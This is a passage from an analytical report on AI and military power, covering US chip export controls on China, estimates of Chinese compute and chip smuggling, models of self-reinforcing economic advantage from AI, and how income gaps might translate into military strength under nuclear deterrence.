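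A force with 80 weapons a day would benefit, because its strikes would double from 40 to 80. But if the officers gain this speed by checking each target less carefully, and the share of correct targets falls from 90% to 75%, the force hits 60 correct targets instead of 36, and 20 wrong ones instead of 4. Grossman and Goldman say that Israel's Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, seems to have made its AI-assisted strikes in Gaza more autonomous by requiring less human confirmation.

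There seem to be no public figures for making such a calculation for language models. Park and colleagues describe public evaluations of complete AI systems for planning operations as limited. Measuring the effect would require error rates with and without the model, and evidence that the extra strikes changed the fighting. Even gains in speed are hard to attribute to AI. Defense One (2023) reported that American officers used Maven to plan supplies for Ukraine and that the United States had sped up deliveries by as much as 30%, but practice alone could have produced that gain.

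Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, provides weak evidence about the effect of language models. The United States had far better aircraft, sensors and munitions than Iran before it had any such model, so a one-sided air campaign would have been likely even without one. An official count of targets struck would not show how much the model contributed.

The war with Iran showed the limits of a general lead in AI. According to the Kyiv Independent, Iranian Shahed drones did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage to American facilities in the Gulf. The American military then began using Sky Map, a Ukrainian system for commanding anti-drone defences, at an air base in Saudi Arabia.

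## American controls on AI chips for China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. In advanced chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department cut off almost all sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Sullivan's policy concentrated on advanced chips, whereas CoCom's controls had covered long lists of goods.

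The controls weaken China's armed forces only if three things happen. The loss of chips must reduce China's compute, the computing power that AI developers use to train and run their systems. Having less compute must lead to weaker AI systems, or fewer copies of them at work. China's forces must then fight worse as a result. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, makes this assumption when it calls access to compute a key determinant of AI progress and says that AI increasingly shapes military power. Researchers have measured the controls' effect on China's compute in some detail, but almost nobody has measured their effect on how well its forces fight.

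### Four years of rules and workarounds

The 2022 rules limited how fast exported chips could do arithmetic and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, slowed the data exchange on its best chips and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. The United States banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. It has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, but its fast memory suits it to running trained models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The United States agreed to allow sales again in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

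In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and an export cap of half the quantity that American customers receive. By the end of May 2026, the government had approved shipping nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*.

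Few of these chips reached China. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that in July the head of American export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal". Chinese import restrictions were now the obstacle. In August Beijing let the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong, and Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why.

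By then the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By allowing these sales, Washington had therefore returned to roughly the policy that Sullivan rejected in 2022. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), Trump suggested in November that Blackwell, the generation in between, might follow in two or three years.

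In the same month, however, the government tightened a different part of the controls. Chinese companies had been legally renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

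Operators with Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The rule exempts chips for social media and other commercial purposes. This exemption will be hard to apply to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which run commercial services and also build advanced models. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for American companies operating there.

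### The gap in chips

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that the United States had about 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips designed for AI) at the end of 2025 and China had about 4.6 million, or a third as many. This ratio overstates China's relative computing power because the count treats all chips alike, regardless of how powerful they are.

About 1.9 million of China's 4.6 million chips are H20s or similar models, and an H20 performs only 15% as many operations per second as an H100. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 4.6 million chips are equivalent to between 1.2 and 2.5 million H100s, depending on the mix of models. The American stock includes newer chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, but the projection leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

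ChinaTalk tried to count everything, using H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would perform as many operations per second:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
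| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk analyst independently arrived at 2.8 million by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use. ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is right within an order of magnitude. The world's total is about 20 million, so if the United States could use all the rest, it would have about six times as much compute as China.

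The new rule on renting could widen this gap more than any earlier measure. If it cut off all remote access and American companies took over the chips, China would be left with 1.8 million H100-equivalents and the ratio would rise to about ten to one. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, gives a lower estimate of rented compute, 24% of China's total. It also reports that people in the industry expect some small operators to smuggle their chips into China instead of finding new customers.

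The third row of the table overstates what Chinese factories can do. In 2024 it emerged that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made about three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei, which ordered them through another Chinese company. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's 910B chips, with one die each, and 650,000 of its 910Cs, with two. Together they need 1.9 million dies, so all of these chips could contain dies made by TSMC.

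Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In a Hudson Institute publication, David Feith, who favours strict controls, cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026. These forecasts count against the claim that the controls have quickly given China a substitute for Nvidia. Beijing's refusal of H200s gives Huawei customers, but Huawei still lacks the factories to supply them.

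### Why the gap in models is smaller

China is about four years behind the United States in chips but much closer in AI models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the four-year figure for the chips TSMC made for Huawei, and Feith says the Huawei chip released in 2026 still trails the H100 of 2022. Mint reports that researchers in both countries put the American lead in models at roughly six months.

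In his RAND commentary, Lennart Heim explains this by comparing compute with factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or sell them everywhere. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with a sixth of the total has enough to train a competitive one. CSIS similarly argues that matching the best model depends on whether one Chinese laboratory can get enough chips, and the national total may be a poor guide to that.

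CSIS thinks China can already build clusters of 100,000 chips, about the size used in the largest American training runs when its paper appeared, and could later match clusters of 300,000 to a million. The second claim looks optimistic. Heim estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Huawei 910Cs, and China has about 650,000, enough for two such clusters. At that ratio, matching 500,000 B200s would take 1.5 million 910Cs. Smuggled chips could make up some of the difference, but Nvidia does not service them. Rented chips are hard to combine into one large cluster because of distance and data rules.

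The controls should therefore affect individual models more as training runs grow. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. There may already be a sign of this effect. Heim predicted in spring 2025 that China would likely match American models within the year, but the estimate from November 2026 still gives the United States a lead of six months. The controls are only one of many possible causes of that lead, which also include better researchers and more money. A six-month lead can also mean a large or a small performance gap, depending on the pace of progress, as the example at the beginning of the report showed.

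Heim argues more broadly that comparing models misses most of the American advantage, because each running copy of a model takes compute. If the two countries had equally good models, and a copy doing the work of one office employee took up one H100, China could run at most 2.8 million such workers and the United States up to 17 million. Heim writes that the American advantage in compute is roughly tenfold, but his chart shows the United States with 77% of the world's total and China with 12%, a ratio of 6.4. At either ratio, the United States could run far more copies of an equally good model.

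### How models and chips spread

A Chinese laboratory can narrow the model gap through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering by trial and error how to produce those answers. But the laboratory needs access to the stronger model, and imitation alone will not take it past that model. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee that investigates China's ruling party, found that even small, efficient Chinese models had benefited from capabilities extracted from American ones. It also found that their developers had used restricted Nvidia chips, so it is hard to tell how much distillation alone contributed.

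Open publication spreads methods as well as models. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model in 2024 using a compact number format that Google introduced and a Microsoft software library for dividing a large model among many chips. Tencent then published its code and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run or adapt the model without paying for the training, and a government cannot recall them.

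Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that left legal supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raises the total to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

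The result depends heavily on the assumption that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling. Epoch AI based this rate partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips. Other evidence at least supports the estimated scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Prosecutors have charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. In one case, an American officer visiting a warehouse in Southeast Asia saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from real ones. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, also traces restricted chips to Chinese universities.

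The formula for a decaying lead in the section on the Soviet Union, in which the lead shrinks as the follower speeds up or copies more, shows how these routes interact with the controls. Any numbers here are guesses, but a six-month lead fits a China that advances at 80% of the American pace on its own and copies 40% of the gap a year:

| China's own pace relative to the American | Share of the gap copied each year | American lead |
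|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 6 months |
| 60%, after tighter chip controls | 40% | 12 months |
| 60%, after tighter chip controls | 80%, with more distillation | 6 months |

If tighter controls led Chinese laboratories to distil twice as effectively, the lead would return to six months. But distillation would not narrow the gap in deployment. A distilled model also needs compute to run, so chip controls limit how many copies can run even when they fail to preserve the lead in models.

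### Gupta, Walker and Reddie's case against the controls

The best-known argument that efficiency defeats chip controls is *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), which studies the same Tencent model, Hunyuan-Large. Tencent says it trained the model on H20s, which the United States still allowed at the time. *Whack-a-Chip* argues that better software made up for the weaker chips. Mixed-precision training, which stores most numbers in a shorter format, can make training up to 2.5 times as fast. A mixture-of-experts design splits a model into specialised parts, which allows a larger model with the same amount of compute. The paper concludes that limits on hardware will always be a step behind.

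The paper also shows how published code can help identify the chips used. Tencent's scripts use a communications library that runs only on Nvidia chips, Google's compact number format, which Nvidia's chips have supported only since 2020, and a form of direct data exchange that Nvidia limits to data-centre chips. This narrows the candidates to a few modern chips but cannot distinguish an H20 from a banned H100. The claim that Tencent trained the model on H20s alone therefore rests on Tencent's own statement, and Gupta and colleagues report that a research team linked to Tencent had used H100s in another project that year. They also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, whereas ChinaTalk puts its arithmetic power at 15% of the H100's. If the lower figure is right for training, Tencent needed far more chips than the paper implies, and its achievement is more impressive.

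Both sides can benefit from more efficient software. If it makes every chip twice as productive, the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays at six to one. But as chips become more productive, the ratio matters less for tasks that need only a limited amount of compute. On the saturating curve from the beginning of the report, if China has just enough compute to reach half the maximum effect on some task, the United States, with six times as much, reaches 86%. If software then makes the same chips ten times as productive, China reaches 91% and the United States 98%, so the performance gap shrinks from 36 points to 7. Whether the controls matter for war therefore depends on which tasks armies give to AI and how close those tasks are to saturation.

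### How much compute military AI needs

Many military uses of AI seen so far need very little compute. The software that locks a Ukrainian drone onto its target runs on a small chip inside the drone, and Russia has found enough such parts for its Lancets despite sanctions. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model for detecting illegal fishing boats can also detect warships. Image models like this are small enough to train on a modest number of chips. The Tencent-linked team used eight H100s in the experiments for its video-game model. The 2026 rule would allow a Chinese company to rent almost a hundred times as many without a licence, so the new controls do little to restrict applications of this size.

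Language models for staff work need more, but not much more. China's armed forces have about two million members. Suppose that one H100 can answer 50 people at once or run ten busy AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own:

| Use across the armed forces | H100s needed | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of members using a chatbot at any moment | 2,000 | 0.07% |
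| One busy agent for every member | 200,000 | 7% |
| Ten busy agents for every member | 2 million | 71% |

The capacities per chip are assumptions, and better software will raise them. Both sides can sound right because critics of the controls have the first row in mind (0.07%) and defenders have the last (71%). An army that used AI agents on the scale of the last row would compete with the whole Chinese economy for chips, and an enemy with six times the compute could run six times as many agents.

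Compute has a more direct military role in cyber operations, because an attacker can make many attempts in parallel. Suppose each attempt by an agent to break into a network has a 0.1% chance of success. A side that can run 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in, and a side that can run 640 has a 47% chance. Having more compute matters little at larger scales, because 5,000 attempts already give a 99% chance. Defenders can also use agents to find and repair the same flaws first, so the effect of more compute depends on how much the opponent has. This makes the ratio between the two sides more important here than in target recognition.

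Even where compute is scarce, a military may have enough, because the government can give it first claim on the country's chips and let companies go without. Similarly, in Alekseev and Lin's trade model, a government that protected its military passed nearly all the loss from American export taxes on to households. If China gave its military priority for chips, the controls would slow its economy well before they slowed its military.

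### What China's military does with AI

Public evidence on Chinese military use consists mostly of research papers and corporate links. In 2024 researchers from Chinese military institutes described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence built on an early version of Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta publishes. The researchers needed compute only to adapt the model, so the project is an example of diffusion through open publication. Their work does not show that any unit used the chatbot in operations. Gupta and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was still using American chips decades after the United States banned such sales.

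Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation into companies licensed to buy the chips. The registered address of one company, New Matrix, was an empty building, and the company's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. The United States had earlier linked two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, to the Chinese military. These links make it plausible that some chips would reach military projects, but companies with military customers also have many civilian uses for chips.

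The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers towards the kind of AI that armies find easiest to use. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate on efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, partly because they lack large-scale compute. Drones and vehicles also need small models that run on cheap hardware. Beijing has its own reasons to favour this approach, so it is unclear how much of the emphasis the compute shortage caused.

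### Evidence that would connect chips to military performance

To show that the controls changed Chinese military performance, researchers would need evidence that the army could not get as much compute as it wanted for a particular programme. Procurement documents might show that it delayed or shrank a programme, or moved it to weaker chips, after October 2022. Researchers could also compare programmes that need a lot of compute with similar ones that need little. If the controls had an effect, the first group should have slowed relative to the second. Researchers would then have to show that the delays affected performance in exercises or combat.

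Part of this does not require Chinese documents. Gupta and colleagues suggest that American agencies choose the tasks that worry them most and train models for them on limited hardware. Repeating the training with different amounts of compute would show where extra chips stop improving the result. That point may be a few hundred chips for target recognition, and more chips than China owns for cyber operations. Officials would at least learn which military uses the controls could affect in principle.

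Nobody has published evidence of either kind. Public estimates cover only chips and models, and even for those ChinaTalk warns that judgments about the success of the controls "can only be based on hunches". Intelligence agencies could rarely answer the same question about the Soviet Union, even with the Farewell papers. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no recent battles in which to look for a difference.

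## Economic dominance through AI as a route to military power

Chip controls are meant to keep a lead in AI from shrinking. Some researchers think a large enough lead would grow on its own, because AI that did most of an economy's work could make its owner far richer than any rival. This would be the most extreme case of the resource link, since a country with a hundred times its rival's income could outspend the rival on its military with a small fraction of its budget.

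The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how a lead could grow that large. The title adapts Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" to describe a self-reinforcing economic lead that widens until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance.

### A lead that widens itself

The model has two countries or blocs, a leader and a follower. Both have AI that can do any work a person can do, so the number of workers no longer limits output. Sytsma tracks how far ahead the leader is in the quality of its technology (x), the deployment of AI across its economy (z), and the computing hardware it owns (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

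The leader starts with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages push all three gaps up. Once these have faded, the gaps follow these equations:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

The income gap y equals x + z if investment responds quickly. The term with τ applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. In that case h replaces z in the first equation and in the income gap, because a country learns only from the AI it runs.

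The λ terms describe what each gap does on its own. A negative λ means that the follower catches up by copying and investing. The other terms are feedbacks. Running AI widely improves it (β), better AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and a richer country buys more hardware (μ). The gaps can widen indefinitely in three ways:

| Loop | How it works | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up research on AI | λx > 0 |
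| Development flywheel | Deployment improves the technology, which leads to more deployment | β × ρ > λx × λz |
| Hardware reinvestment | Income buys hardware, which allows more deployment, which raises income | β × μ > λx × (λh + μ) |

The last two loops can run even while the follower is catching up in every area. Suppose that each gap would shrink by 20% a year if left alone, and that the leader begins 11% ahead in both technology and deployment. Its income is then 1.22 times the follower's. If hardware is plentiful and β equals ρ, everything depends on the strength of the feedback:

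| β and ρ | Income gap after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.22-fold |
| 0.3 | 4.4-fold |
| 0.35 | 56-fold |
| 0.4 | 55,000-fold |

A small change in an unmeasured number determines whether a lead fades or grows absurdly large. The lead can grow that large because the model assumes that followers close the same fraction of the gap however far behind they are. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

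### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the true strength of these feedbacks, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years and the gap was still widening:

| Head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
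| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap closed by itself in about 20% of runs, however long the head start was. In this model, a longer lead makes the eventual gap larger, but whether the gap widens at all depends almost entirely on the feedbacks.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had an intelligence explosion, 80 relied on hardware reinvestment and two on the development flywheel. The flywheel is rare because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

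These shares depend on the parameter ranges. They are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start. β and ρ range from 0 to 1, although 0.4 was enough to produce a 55,000-fold gap in the example above.

The upper limit for λx also has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, then assumes that automated research would quadruple that pace, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. The result, about 0.5 a year, is how much faster the leader's technology would grow. But the model multiplies it by the existing gap, so once the leader is more than 2.7 times ahead, the gap widens faster than the estimate supports.

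### Why acting early helps the follower

Sytsma then let the follower respond. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Both began when the leader's income reached five times the follower's, and the table shows how often they prevented a hundredfold gap:

| Route to the gap | Response | Weak version | Medium | Strong |
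|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion | Containment | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| No intelligence explosion | Denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No intelligence explosion | Containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

An early response can achieve more than a stronger late one, because a self-reinforcing gap widens faster as it grows. Suppose the logarithm of the income gap grows by 20% a year. The leader then needs 9.5 years to go from twice the follower's income to a hundred times, but only 3.5 years to go from ten times to a hundred. If the follower acts at the twofold gap and cuts the growth rate to 15%, it delays the hundredfold gap by 3.2 years. If it waits until the gap is tenfold, it needs a cut almost twice as large to get the same delay.

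Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength, but the results support this mainly for intelligence explosions. In those cases, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early and rarely if it starts late. Without an explosion, strength matters a great deal, and strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points.

Another reason the policies do poorly against explosions is that their effects are small. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, which is too little to stop an explosion with a λx of 0.3. Denial also requires the follower to supply something the leader needs. China supplies the magnets in American fighter radars, but few followers have that kind of control over a leader's supply chain.

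### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma's model includes only two blocs, which do not trade goods with each other. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson asked what happens when there are other countries. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay.

His main argument concerns growth that speeds up. Today, countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson uses an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

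Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is the starting output and k sets the pace. If one economy is twice as large as another and starts out growing at 4% a year, the two develop like this:

| Year | Growth of the larger economy | Growth of the smaller economy | Larger economy's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% | 67% |
| 10 | 7% | 2.5% | 73% |
| 20 | 20% | 3.3% | 86% |
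| 24 | 100% | 3.8% | 96% |

The equation gives infinite output in year 25, so physical limits would have to stop the process before then. Davidson thinks output might one day double within weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also show how a constant lead in time can become a growing lead in output. They use a curve in which output is e^(t^n), with n above 1. If n is 2 and t is measured in decades, a country that stays one year ahead has 1.2 times its follower's output after ten years, 2.7 times after fifty and 7.5 times after a hundred.

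Trade weakens Davidson's argument. Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, so an America with 25% of world output could not outgrow a trading bloc with the other 75%. The leader needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, so the 70% figure is right only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.

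Davidson does not think the leader's dependence on trade would protect other countries, even though no country can make everything it needs. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of the total, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. The leader could also loosen its trade ties gradually.

Davidson takes the diffusion objection most seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. This is another form of the security externality, since each sale strengthens another country's industry. To prevent it, the government would have to bar American companies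 from many of their most profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an American-led bloc that extended its chip controls or by a small group that had seized power. He is unsure whether diffusion would prevent economic dominance.

His other argument is that a country could claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. A country with 60% of world output might capture only 60% of these resources. Its share would not grow, but its temporary lead would become permanent, because rivals could no longer catch up once technology stopped improving.

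### How much of the income becomes arms

Neither Sytsma nor Davidson extends the argument to war. Sytsma writes that the model traces income gaps, "not military or geopolitical power", and Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

How large a share of income goes to arms matters less as the gap grows. The table shows what the follower would have to spend to match the leader's arms budget if the two had equal populations:

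| Leader's income relative to the follower's | Follower's arms share if the leader spends 3% | Follower's arms share if the leader spends 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4% | 13% |
| 5 times | 15% | 50% |
| 10 times | 30% | 100% |
| 100 times | 300% | 1,000% |

The first row is the average outcome of the runs in which the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold. A determined follower can match the leader's military spending at that gap. At a gap of more than 33-fold, it could not match even a leader that spent 3% of its output on its military.

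Sytsma's model measures income per person, but the two populations are unlikely to be equal. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if the United States had a hundred times China's income per person, its total income would be 25 times China's. The model also has only one good, so a country with a hundred times the income can make a hundred times as many missiles. If AI raised the output of software far more than the output of steel and explosives, the gap in weapons would be much smaller than the gap in income.

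Spending on arms also competes with the investment that widens the gap. Suppose that β is 0.9 in the hardware reinvestment loop and that the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own. Under Sytsma's conversion of μ into a share of income, the loop runs only if the leader invests more than about 3.6% of its income in AI hardware. If the leader cut that investment from 5% to 3% to spend more on arms, its lead would begin to shrink. In the model, an intelligence explosion does not depend on this investment, so it would leave far more income free for arms.

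### Gross and net resources

The size of an economy can be a poor guide to a state's usable power. Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that power depends on a country's net resources, meaning its assets minus its liabilities, rather than on gross measures such as GDP and population. A large poor country needs most of its output to feed and govern its people. China's economy was larger than Britain's when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42.

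Beckley's simple index multiplies GDP by GDP per person. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book on American power, explains that GDP per person stands in for how efficiently a state's forces use their resources. For example, a country of 10 people who each produce 1 has 2.5 times the GDP of a country with one person who produces 4, but it scores 10 on the index and the smaller country scores 16.

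By this index, the leader in Sytsma's extreme runs would be 10,000 times as strong as a follower with an equal population. That is hard to take literally, because richer countries in past wars also tended to have more skilled soldiers, whereas a country could become rich from its data centres without its army improving.

Battles offer little guidance about gaps of this size. In Beckley's earlier study, an attacker with twice the defender's income per head had a loss-exchange ratio 27% lower than an attacker with equal income. If every further doubling had the same effect, a hundredfold gap would lower the ratio by 88%. But his regression used the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income, which cannot exceed 100%. If the effect is proportional to that share, the ratio can fall by at most 61%.

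### Time to build forces

Forces grow more slowly than income because they accumulate over years and weapons take time to develop. Suppose that two rivals start with equal incomes and equal forces, worth five years of arms purchases each. The leader's income then grows a hundredfold in ten years while the follower's stays the same, and both keep spending 3% of income on arms. The result depends on how long it takes to turn money into usable forces:

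| Time from payment to usable forces | Leader's forces relative to the follower's in year ten | Leader's probability of winning (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 times | 0.94 |
| 1 year | 9.4 times | 0.90 |
| 5 years | 2.0 times | 0.66 |
| 10 years | Equal | 0.50 |

With a five-year delay, a hundredfold lead in income gives only a twofold lead in forces. Major weapons took 8 to 15 years to develop during the Cold War. If that remained true, the leader would be far richer than its rival in year ten but no stronger. Even with a five-year delay, the leader's forces would be nearly 14 times the follower's if it raised its arms spending to 30% of income from the start.

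AI could shorten the delay by designing weapons and running factories. Davidson estimates that the stock of factories and machines might double about once a year after AI can do all human work. Testing, training and reorganisation would still take time. They delayed the military use of electricity more than a shortage of factories did.

### The rival's incentive to strike first

The years before the leader's forces arrive are also the follower's last chance to fight on equal terms. If war would cost each side a fifth of what is at stake, a follower that fights now with even chances can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the stakes. If it waits, the stronger leader can demand concessions that reflect the new balance. With m at 1, waiting is better for the follower only if it expects the leader's forces to stay below 2.3 times its own. In the example above, they would pass that level soon after year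 ten, even with a five-year delay.

A preventive attack would probably aim at computing hardware. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) build a qualitative model of national competition in which compute determines a country's power in AI. A rival can reduce that power by attacking data centres, electricity or water supplies, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. They assume that compute determines power and do not test it.

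Such a strike might gain the follower little time. If it cut the leader's income advantage from fivefold to 2.5-fold, but the logarithm of that advantage kept growing at a continuous rate of 20% a year, the advantage would return to fivefold in less than three years. The follower would have to keep attacking or destroy the leader's ability to rebuild.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Governments may dismiss the threat as science fiction until it is obvious, and they may not be able to eliminate a rival's AI programme. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis,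 and Rendall and his co-authors think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. In Sytsma's model, the best time to act would have passed by then.

### Nuclear weapons and income

Nuclear weapons change the follower's incentive to strike first. If the damage it would suffer in a war equals at least half the value of what is at stake, fighting now is worth nothing or less, and waiting is always at least as good.

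Nuclear weapons also limit what the leader can do once it is rich. Thirty of the follower's warheads that survived an attack and reached their targets would do the same damage to a country a hundred times richer as to one with equal income. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the American one, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. A rich leader could spend heavily on missile defences and on finding hidden launchers, so income would matter if AI made these methods work. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures would defeat them.

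A nuclear threat is most believable when a state's survival is at stake. It is much less believable over a distant ally or a few islands, where the leader's larger navy and air force could still decide the outcome. Taiwan falls in between, because China regards it as its own territory and much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made there.

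## Superintelligence and the claim of decisive advantage

Wealth alone does not let a leader overcome a nuclear-armed rival, but some writers think superintelligence would. Their argument depends mainly on the performance link. They argue that the leader's AI would invent weapons so far ahead of the rival's that the rival could neither defend itself nor retaliate.

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" means enough superiority for complete world domination. Other writers make the weaker claim of a decisive military advantage, which is the ability to destroy a rival's forces with few losses. Some of the dispute comes from treating these claims as the same.

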